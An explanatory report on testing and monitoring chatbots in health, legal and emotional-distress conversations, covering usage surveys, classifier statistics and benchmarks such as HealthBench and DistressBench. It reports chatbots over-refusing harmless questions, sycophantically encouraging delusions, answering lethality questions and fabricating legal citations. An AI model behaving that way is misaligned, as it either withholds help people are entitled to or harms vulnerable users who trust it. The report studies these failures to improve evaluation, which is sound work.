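# Testing and monitoring AI systems that handle health, legal and emotional matters

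## What makes a topic sensitive, and what a chatbot is made of

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a consumer product built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to whatever a person types. People ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets, but also about chest pain, eviction notices and feelings of hopelessness. Health, law and emotional distress are sensitive topics because a wrong or badly worded answer can seriously harm the person asking. Developers and outside researchers study how chatbots handle these topics at two stages. Pre-deployment testing is a set of structured checks done before the public can use the system, and monitoring is the ongoing measurement of how the released system behaves with real users.

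Many people use chatbots for health and emotional matters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. One in five used them for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gives a health figure of 34% from a second Pew survey in June. The difference is probably due more to wording than to growth, since the June survey listed eight health-related reasons and counted anyone who gave at least one. In that survey, a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work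 out what was causing symptoms, and 18% to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

The best figures on legal questions come from the UK, where the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233, or about one in six, had discussed it with a chatbot (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Only 6% of those chatbot users relied on AI alone.

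The largest number is OpenAI's figure for its own product, more than 300 million people a week bringing health questions to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, July 2026). Five weeks earlier OpenAI was still giving 230 million, and neither announcement defines a health question, so the figures are better read as an order of magnitude than as a trend.

### One message and two opposite errors

Suppose a person writes that they lost their job today and, in the same message, asks a short, unrelated factual question whose answer is in any guidebook. The answer is harmless for nearly everyone who asks, but someone who is thinking about suicide could use it to plan an attempt.

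If the person is in danger, a chatbot that offers sympathy about the job and then supplies the fact has given a reply that can hurt the user, which is called harmful compliance. The term also covers confirming a delusion. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore et al., 2025) found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusional thinking in realistic therapy settings, probably because the models tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

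Suppose the chatbot declines to answer, prints a helpline number and stops. If the person was only curious, this is over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging on a request the system should have helped with. The same reply can fail a person who is in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argue that cutting off a conversation during a crisis may itself be a harm. A better reply would probably acknowledge the lost job, ask how the person is coping and withhold the fact for now. Some crisis hotlines follow a similar routine of asking plainly about suicidal thoughts, persuading the person to accept help and then referring them to it. But a product that did this after every piece of bad news would be tiresome, and most of the people it questioned would be fine.

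A single chatbot can be too cautious on one kind of question and too free on another. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Gemini would not state how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT would not name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, but both it and Claude directly answered some questions about lethality. Making ChatGPT more cautious across the board would therefore not have fixed both of its errors.

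A chatbot can fail people with legal or medical questions by giving a confident wrong answer or by only referring them to a professional. One person in the British study had just received a text from a bailiff and wanted a script for the phone call. That person could lose money or property by following a confident script based on the wrong rule, but a bare suggestion to consult a solicitor is of little use to someone who has to make the call that afternoon. In the June Pew survey, 15% of adults used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. False reassurance is dangerous in that situation, and a chatbot that always says "see a doctor" doesn't help them decide.

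### Why these answers are hard to test

A programmer can check a piece of code by running it. Nothing so simple exists for the message about the lost job.

Testing is hard partly because serious cases are rare. OpenAI estimates that well below one percent of users show signs of suicidal crisis in a given week, so a random sample of ordinary conversations contains very few of them. Testers usually have to invent cases, and these may not resemble real ones. Outcomes are also slow to appear and hard to trace. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years, which is longer than testers can wait. Legal harm appears sooner but is also hard to trace. A person who got the wrong filing deadline from a chatbot finds out weeks later, when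 a court rejects the claim, and nobody at the company hears about it.

Intent is ambiguous even to specialists. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in December 2025 that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are often unclear and that the right response is not always clear-cut. Clinicians draw on a person's history, because past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide. A chatbot usually has only the user's messages, which may be indirect, such as a remark about being a burden to others. Risk can also rise and fall within one conversation, so a label that was right at the tenth message may be wrong by the thirtieth.

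Saltz and Leibowicz report that mental health professionals also disagree about whether to sort people into risk levels at all, since some people labeled "low-risk" act soon afterwards and some labeled "high-risk" suffer from the treatment that follows. In February 2026, Google's public policy had Gemini redirect a high-risk message to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI had ChatGPT offer calming exercises along with the helpline. A tester who grades both products by a single standard is therefore taking a side in an unsettled clinical question.

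JUSTICE points to evidence that chatbots with a warm manner are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate replies. If that holds widely, tests that use calm, well-organised questions will overstate how well a chatbot serves the people who need it most. Real conversations would make better test material, but they are among the most private records a company holds. Even among Americans who use chatbots for health, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 26% were not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Competition and legal worries, including lawsuits over users' deaths, also limit what companies share with outsiders.

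### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is a product that combines a model with instructions, filters, banners and an interface, sometimes with human staff behind it. Each part can fail in its own way, and all of them could miss the message about the lost job.

The model is the trained network that writes the text. Developers shape its behavior by rewarding some replies over others during training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company acknowledges that this behavior can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. A model can also miss danger when the user sounds cheerful. In OpenAI's example, a user who has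 not slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock, and the model might treat this as playful and go along with it.

Before the user's first message, the product gives the model standing instructions called the system prompt. On Claude.ai, these include guidance on sensitive conversations. Rewriting the system prompt is a quick way to fix a problem because it doesn't require retraining the model, but the fix applies only to that product. Other companies use the same model through an API, a developer connection that leaves out most of the consumer product, and they write their own instructions or none. The person who lost a job could therefore get quite different replies from the same model in two apps.

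Classifiers are programs that run alongside a conversation and sort messages or whole conversations into categories, such as possible suicide risk or none. OpenAI uses them to block replies that go against the model's safety training, and says that when content that should be blocked gets through, it is usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Anthropic uses them more widely across its safety work. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that a classifier can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A filter that checks one message at a time for suicide-related words would find none in one that mentions a lost job and asks for a guidebook fact.

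On Claude.ai, a classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a crisis banner with links to helplines in the user's country. Anthropic's help page adds a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through a crisis. If the classifier misses a case, no banner appears. The banner can also appear without helping. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call will bring police to their door or lead to an involuntary hospital stay, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that a phone number is not a safety plan.

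Human review, if a company has it, comes last. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults name a friend or relative whom it may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps: automated systems detect a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, a small trained team reads the case, and the contact then gets a short notice without any of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, which is fast for a staffed process but may be slow for an emergency. The feature protects only people who signed up and whose contact accepted, and the reviewers see only what the automated systems pass on.

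This distinction matters when reading test results, because a score may describe either the model or the product. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, and refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects. The company ran these tests on its own models and left out the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. The results are therefore of little use for judging what a user of Claude.ai would have met, with the instructions and the banner in place. The nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude as a product, using accounts that represented 13- to 17-year-olds, on the app and the website, with free and paid plans and with memory on and off. That is closer to real use, but there are more combinations to test. Testers can also easily pick the wrong part of a product.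 When OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate space in ChatGPT for health, more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four terms help describe how well a classifier works. Prevalence is the share of users, messages or conversations in which something occurs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The invented counts below show how the four are related, using 100,000 conversations in which the person is at risk in 100.

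| | Person at risk | Person not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence here is 0.1%. Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and specificity is 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%. Despite these high rates, the positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,089, about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. This happens because true cases are rare. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk, which is 999 people, while only 100 people are at risk. With the same classifier and a prevalence of 1%, the positive predictive value would be about 48%.

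Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A banner shown to someone who did not need it causes brief irritation. An alert sent to a relative in error exposes something private and may damage trust, which is a good reason to have a person review the flag first. A company can also change the threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. Lowering it catches more of the ten missed people but adds to the 999 false alarms.

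A company does not have the data in the bottom row of the table. It can easily find and check flagged conversations, but the ten missed cases are among 98,911 conversations that nobody has reason to open. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding even one missed case. Estimates of sensitivity in live use are therefore much less reliable than estimates of positive predictive value. Both also depend on what counts as a true case. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, its systems respond to fiction on these themes and to users who are worried about somebody else, so a flag on a novelist's draft is correct by the company's definition, even though nobody is in danger.

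### From refusing to helping

Early safety work on these subjects concentrated on refusal. Testers sent a model dangerous requests and counted how often it declined. Search engines had shown crisis numbers beside such queries for more than a decade, and chatbots followed the same practice, declining the request, giving the number and saying nothing more. Counting refusals is simple because they are easy to recognise, but a model that refused everything would get full marks.

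In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, a fault that counting refusals would not have caught. That year, clinicians also began to grade what replies contained. Santos and colleagues, whose work Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, scored six models on five behaviours, including acknowledging the risk, expressing concern and inviting the person to keep talking. Few of the models consistently kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues tested an open model from the Allen Institute for AI on the same five behaviours and found that it became less likely to invite further talk as the signs of suicide risk grew stronger, which is the reverse of good clinical practice.

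The companies changed their methods over the same period. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5. It rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, even if that answer is partial. Anthropic's tests that December included harmless and ambiguous requests as well as dangerous ones, and its tests of whole conversations checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. By June 2026, OpenAI was grading health replies with scoring guides written by physicians, which covered accuracy, communication and when to send someone to a doctor. In a separate comparison, a panel of physicians rated replies from its GPT-5.5 Instant model above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

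That is a far more demanding test than counting refusals, though OpenAI designed it, ran it on its own product and published the result. The difficulty also comes earlier, because someone first has to write down what a good answer is. In March 2026, the Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people from AI companies, clinical practice and research to OpenAI's New York offices. They broadly agreed that it was not enough for each company to measure its own systems against its own criteria.

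## Defining good answers and writing fixed tests for them

Teams that test chatbots on sensitive topics take roughly the same steps before grading replies. They list possible harms and rank them by severity, work with clinicians to write down desired and undesired replies, and turn these into test conversations. They attach a scoring guide to each conversation, listing the criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to mark the reply. The test is fixed because every model receives the same user messages, written in advance.

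### From a list of harms to a test conversation

Listing harms is easier than ranking them. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review that Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in August 2026. They started from 3,137 papers, kept 119 and catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. But they concluded that it remains unclear how often made-up facts, bias and sycophancy occur, and how they affect users. Without those rates, a team has to rank harms by judgment because it can't multiply frequency by severity as an insurer would.

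OpenAI explained some of its choices in October 2025, when it extended its routine safety tests beyond suicide and self-harm. It added psychosis and mania because they are fairly common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. Depression is more common, but OpenAI's work on suicide already covered its most acute form. The company also added emotional reliance on the chatbot. It estimates that about as many users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week as have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Ranking topics by frequency alone would therefore give these two equal priority, which few clinicians would accept.

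For the message about the lost job, most clinicians would probably rank supplying the fact as the worst error, followed by ending the conversation and then by questioning someone who was only curious. They might disagree about how much worse the first error is than the second, and they would have to put a number on that difference in a scoring guide.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's five-step process. The company first defines the problem by mapping types of harm, then starts to measure it with tests, data from real conversations and research with users. Outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then tries to reduce the harm by training the model further and changing the product. Finally, it measures again and repeats the work where the fix fell short. Because measurement starts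 before the expert review, the experts can react to actual failures, but the company has already chosen what to count by then.

During this work, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and what the model should and shouldn't do in it. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania, and weaker signals such as an isolated delusion. The emotional reliance guide distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network OpenAI had built helped with this work over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated replies from different models or gave general advice.

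In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and putting thoughts into their head. In the desired reply, ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no outside force can insert thoughts, offers exercises for calming panic, suggests people and a crisis line to contact, and asks what feels most frightening. A reply could fail by agreeing about the aircraft or by dismissing the user along with the belief. "Be supportive" and "don't confirm delusions" are hard to combine as abstract rules, and a written example gives trainers and graders something to copy.

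Another of OpenAI's examples is more debatable. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is meant to add to what people give, not replace them. It also says the user can come to it at any time, and it ends with a question that invites more conversation. A clinician who worries about dependence might well score the answer lower for that ending.

Once a team has such examples, it can turn one case into several test conversations by changing one detail at a time. The user who lost a job might be fourteen, or might say they are a burden to others. In another version, the user doesn't mention a job and asks only the guidebook question. The right reply to that version is just the fact, and without it in the test, the team can't detect over-refusal.

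### What OpenAI's before-and-after scores mean

OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of its three areas. It then used automated graders, which are language models that score replies, to compare the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the version it released on October 3. The table shows the share of replies that complied with the desired behavior and how much the share of noncompliant replies fell. The last column gives OpenAI's own estimate of how much that noncompliant share fell in real conversations.

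| Area | August version | October version | Fall in bad replies on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so it warns against reading the 27% as the share of all conversations with people showing signs of psychosis that ChatGPT handled well in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. An easier test would have been of little use to its engineers, because when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, a state called saturation, a test can no longer show whether a change helped.

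A model's score on a hard test can be very different from its success rate in everyday use. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 conversations in a week touch on mental health, and that 1,000 of them are as hard as those in the test. The old model fails on 73% of the hard ones, which is 730, and on 1% of the others, which is 990, so its overall failure rate is about 1.7%. If a new model fails on only 8% of the hard ones and is no better on the rest, the test score rises from 27% to 92%, but total failures fall by only a little over a third, from 1,720 to 1,070. Of the remaining failures, 990 are in the easier conversations that the test leaves out.

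A test made from old models' failures also concentrates on those models' weak spots. A new model with different weak spots will do better on it even if it is no better overall. This may partly explain why, on the two subjects OpenAI had only just begun to test, bad replies fell further on the test than in its estimate for real use. On suicide and self-harm, which it had tested for longer, the two figures nearly match. OpenAI gave only relative falls for real use, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT gave a bad reply before or after the update.

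A more basic limit is that OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. The higher scores are good evidence that the model moved toward the company's definition of a good reply, but not that the definition is right. As a partial check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. However, these clinicians belonged to OpenAI's network, and any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of verdicts.

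It is also unclear what the automated graders checked. The October post presents the scores as compliance with desired behavior. The *Addendum* lists what appear to be the same results, 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health, as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies forbid. A reply can easily avoid forbidden content and still be poor, so the 92% is a much weaker result if the *Addendum*'s description is correct.

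### How HealthBench turns a reply into a number

In May 2025 OpenAI released a test with finer grading. HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025) describes 5,000 conversations that simulate exchanges between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. The model has to write the best possible reply to the last message. OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Each conversation has its own scoring guide written by physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

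Every criterion in a guide carries points, positive for something a good reply contains and negative for something it should not contain. The formula is:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets, negative ones included ÷ total positive points available

An invented scoring guide for the message about the lost job has four criteria. A reply earns 10 points for asking how the person is coping, 5 for mentioning someone they could talk to, and 5 for inviting them to continue the conversation. It loses 8 for supplying the fact. The score is the reply's total divided by 20, the sum of the positive points. A chatbot that asks how the person is coping and then supplies the fact scores (10 − 8) / 20 = 10%. One that declines, gives a helpline number and stops scores 5 / 20 = 25%. A reply that only supplies the fact scores −8 / 20 = −40%.

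The refusal scores higher than the kind but dangerous reply only because of the size of the penalty. If the physician had set the penalty at 4 points, the dangerous reply would have scored 30%, more than the refusal. The weights therefore contain the ranking of harms, but someone who sees only an average score never looks at them. Points also offset one another, so a reply that mentions a person to talk to and invites more conversation scores 50% even if it leaves out the most important element, asking how the user is coping.

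OpenAI reports HealthBench results when it releases new models. The scores below are out of 100 and come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report it published in August with a new default model for ChatGPT. "Hard" contains conversations that are difficult for models, "Consensus" uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and "Professional" covers questions from clinicians.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
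|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

The Consensus version is close to saturation, and the oldest and newest models score less than one point apart on it. Models still have plenty of room to improve on the other three. A sound reply loses points for every useful thing it leaves out, so a score of 55 on the main test doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were wrong.

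The figures are also corrected for length. A long reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. OpenAI measured how scores rise with length in its own models. It now subtracts points from replies longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones, at a rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters on the main test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,514 characters on average, 486 fewer than 2,000, so OpenAI added 2.9 points to its raw score of 52.1.

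In the main result, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points with this correction and 1.2 points without it, so about two-thirds of the reported gain comes from the correction. Saying the same thing in fewer words probably helps a worried reader, but it doesn't improve the medical content. The gain on the Professional version is about 16 points with or without the correction, so it is much stronger evidence that the answers themselves got better.

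### Mental health beyond emergencies

HealthBench can also give a result for mental health, but the relevant conversations must first be picked out, because OpenAI labeled them by the behavior they test, such as hedging or referring someone to emergency care, not by medical specialty. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a language model to select the conversations in which the user's main need concerned mental health. Clinicians then checked the selection in two rounds, with known non-matches hidden among the cases to test their attention. This left 610 conversations, about 12% of the total.

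The team ran 20 models on the 610 conversations and used three automated graders from different companies. Two of the models refused often enough to show in the results. The leading models were statistically tied, which could mean that they are about equally good or that 610 conversations are too few to separate them. Either way, a hospital or regulator couldn't use this test to choose among them.

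In September 2026, OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a dedicated mental health test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad criteria fixed in advance, so they revealed little about the wider range of conversations, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or how to support someone else.

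The figures for MentalHealthBench's size come from a machine-generated news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), which lists 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria written by clinicians from 22 countries. That is a little over four criteria per conversation, so each scoring guide can cover only the main points. The conversations range from non-acute problems to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and carers. An average score could hide poor handling of emergencies behind good advice about everyday stress, so separate scores for each level of severity would be more useful than the total. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published just two weeks later, has a section on MentalHealthBench next to the one on HealthBench.

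### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of crisis replies. It tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers did the work at Scale AI, which is not one of the large chatbot developers but is not a disinterested party either. It sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, whose model came first, bought a large stake in it in 2025.

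Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. The cases cover 23 kinds of situation, from acute distress to the period after an attempt, and vary in the user's age, how openly the user states the danger and how far any plan has gone. For nearly all the cases, a Google model drafted a scoring guide from the clinician's notes, and the clinician then revised it. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The finished guides contain 6,901 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion names one behavior and has a weight from 1 to 20. Three automated graders decide by majority whether a reply shows that behavior.

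The formula differs from HealthBench's only in that it gives points for avoiding harm instead of deducting them for causing it. Suppose the guide for the lost-job message gave 8 points for withholding the fact instead of deducting 8 for supplying it. The kind but dangerous reply would then score 10 out of 28 available points, or 36%, compared with 10% under HealthBench's formula. Because identical clinical judgments can produce very different scores on the two tests, comparing a DistressBench score with a HealthBench score isn't meaningful.

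The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median was 71.4% and the lowest score 41.2%. These scores are mostly partial credit, since the median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, and the best model in 40.4%. Many neighboring models were too close to rank, so Rein and colleagues sorted the 25 models into 12 bands. Reference replies edited by clinicians scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet the criteria. The clinicians could see the guide as they worked, so the figure doesn't show how well they would do without it.

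The averages for each kind of behavior are more useful than the ranking:

| Behavior | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Adds safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

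The models mostly avoided doing harm but were much weaker at calming a situation and directing the person to help. A test that counted only refusals or dangerous replies would have missed this weakness. The disclaimer row deserves less weight because the drafting model worked from a fixed list of seven behaviors and so put a disclaimer criterion into every guide. Rein and colleagues treat this as a feature of their method, not a clinical finding.

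Of the 36,337 graded conversations in which the models fully recognised the crisis, 12,824 (35.3%) missed at least one step toward help that the clinician had specified. That figure is easy to misread because it includes incomplete help, such as a general hotline where the clinician wanted a particular service. The team examined 200 of these 12,824 conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% offered no route to human help. If that rate holds for all 12,824, it amounts to roughly 2% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis.

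Part of the gap arises because the graders looked only at the last reply in longer conversations. In 21% of the longer cases the team examined, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but didn't repeat it. Rein and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an abandoned earlier turn doesn't help the user. The rule seems too strict for a phone number, which is still on the screen two messages later, although someone in acute distress may not scroll back.

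Length affects scores here, as it does in HealthBench. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first with the longest replies, typically 747 words against 320 for the median model, but fell to seventh after a simple adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. But a person in crisis may not read a 747-word reply, and no criterion in the guides could measure whether they did.

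A further experiment suggests that some of the lost points reflect a disagreement about what a good reply is. Rein and colleagues took criteria that a model had failed and showed the model its own reply next to one that met the criterion. In cases that made up 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify which reply met the criterion once it saw the wording, but did not choose that reply as the better message to send. When asked why they had left out resources, models argued in 39.4% of cases that the omission was right. These explanations could be rationalisations, or the clinicians could have asked for too much, and the study was not designed to determine which.

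One of the systems returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, which has more to do with the product's filters than with the model. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew steadily more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning.

### General criteria or a guide for every case

DistressBench and HealthBench have a separate guide for each conversation. Other testers apply the same criteria to every reply. In CounselBench, a University of Southern California study, 100 mental health professionals graded replies to 100 questions, according to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*. *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces the study's scales for automated graders: 1 to 5 for overall quality, empathy, specificity and toxicity, and 1 to 4 for factual consistency. Graders also judge whether the reply gives medical advice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, checks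 every conversation for the same 14 behaviors.

General criteria are cheaper than case-specific ones, and they make results comparable across cases. They also work on conversations for which no physician has written a guide, which is a decisive advantage after release. This is why OpenAI can use its taxonomies both before and after release.

A general verdict, such as "unsafe", is also easier to interpret than a percentage of points. In a study led by Rachel Draelos with clinicians from several US hospitals, published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026, 16 physicians graded 888 answers. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama had each answered the same 222 patient questions in internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. The physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, as SmarterArticles reports. Llama had the most problematic answers, at 43.2%, and 13.5% of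 GPT-4o's answers (30 of 222) were unsafe. With so few questions, GPT-4o's true rate could easily be four or five percentage points higher or lower. GPT-4o is also no longer available in ChatGPT, so the figures describe an earlier generation of products.

General criteria fit some cases badly. Giving medical advice may be a fault in a reply on a counseling forum, but it is the purpose of a health answer. A developer whose model scores 3 out of 5 for empathy also learns little about what to change. The CounselBench instructions, again as *CARE-MH* reproduces them, tell the model to assume there will be no further interaction. A model that follows them has little reason to ask how the person is coping, although asking is the most valuable thing it could do in the lost-job case.

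A scoring guide written for one case can name the exact service, question or warning the case calls for, so a developer can see what a reply was missing. But such a guide is expensive and depends heavily on the clinician who wrote it. Even a criterion about a single behavior can be vague. The clinicians who checked DistressBench agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the distress, because the guides didn't specify whether the reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in other ways. Rein and colleagues also found only a weak link between a model's score and clinicians' overall judgment of its replies, so they don't treat the score as a measure of care delivered.

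A scoring guide covers only the problems that the physician who wrote it foresaw, so a reply can meet every criterion, add an unforeseen dangerous remark and still score 100%. A grader who judges the safety of the whole reply would catch that remark. The two methods miss different problems, so a careful team would probably write a detailed guide for each test conversation and add one general question about whether the reply as a whole is safe.

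### Invented questions and real ones

These tests also depend on where their questions come from. Clinicians wrote the messages in DistressBench and were told to imitate the broken syntax and mood swings of people in distress. HealthBench and MentalHealthBench also use simulated questions, and the 222 questions in the physicians' study were written to sound like those of real patients. CounselBench took its 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users.

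Invented questions don't expose anyone's private life, so a team can publish them and let others repeat the test. They can cover situations that are too rare to collect, and the author knows what the imagined user is going through, which is usually impossible to establish from a stranger's message. Authors can also vary one feature and hold the rest constant. This let Rein and colleagues report that models scored almost the same with under-18s as with adults, and hardly better when a user was already acting on a plan than when they were still making one. The drawback is that the questions contain only what a clinician expects a person in distress to write.

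Real questions avoid that problem but have others. People who post on a therapists' forum have chosen to ask professionals in public, and may explain themselves more fully than someone typing to a chatbot. Their questions and the therapists' answers may also be in a model's training data. The DistressBench team keeps half of its 718 conversations private to guard against the same risk.

Whether a test uses ordinary or deliberately hard questions affects what its rates mean. Draelos and colleagues, who warned that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice from chatbots, meant their 222 questions to be ordinary. Their unsafe rates of 5% to 13.5% are therefore closer to everyday use than OpenAI's scores on deliberately hard cases. They would match everyday use only if the questions had the same mix of subjects and difficulty as those people actually ask, and were worded the same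 way.

Developers have the best supply of real questions. OpenAI draws its hardest safety tests from ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't inspect. It tests factual accuracy with three sets of prompts. One contains anonymised conversations in which users had reported an error, so it misses errors that users didn't notice, such as false reassurance about a symptom. Another contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An automated grader with web access checks the claims in each reply. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Checking claims finds false statements, but a reply with no false statements can still leave out a fact that the person needed.

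## Testing answers to legal questions

Legal answers are in one way easier to check than answers about health or distress. A good one cites the statutes and court decisions it relies on, and a tester can look them up. But the right answer differs from state to state, and it can change suddenly when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a decision. An answer that leaves out a deadline can cause someone to lose their home. People who aren't lawyers also tend to leave out the fact that decides their case, because they don't know which fact that is.

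Suppose a tenant writes that their landlord gave them papers telling them to leave within two weeks, and asks whether the landlord can do that. The tenant doesn't mention where they live, when the papers arrived, or whether they are a letter from the landlord or a court summons. A chatbot replies that a landlord needs a court order to evict anyone, that the tenant has ten days to respond to the court, and that the state's highest court confirmed this in 2015, at page 112 of its decision. A tester can run four checks on this hypothetical reply, starting with the one that takes the least work.

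### Four checks on one reply

The tester first checks whether the 2015 decision exists. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is enough for many American cases. The case name also has to match the volume and page number, because a chatbot can attach the wrong name to a real reference. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, most of them in cases where people represented themselves.

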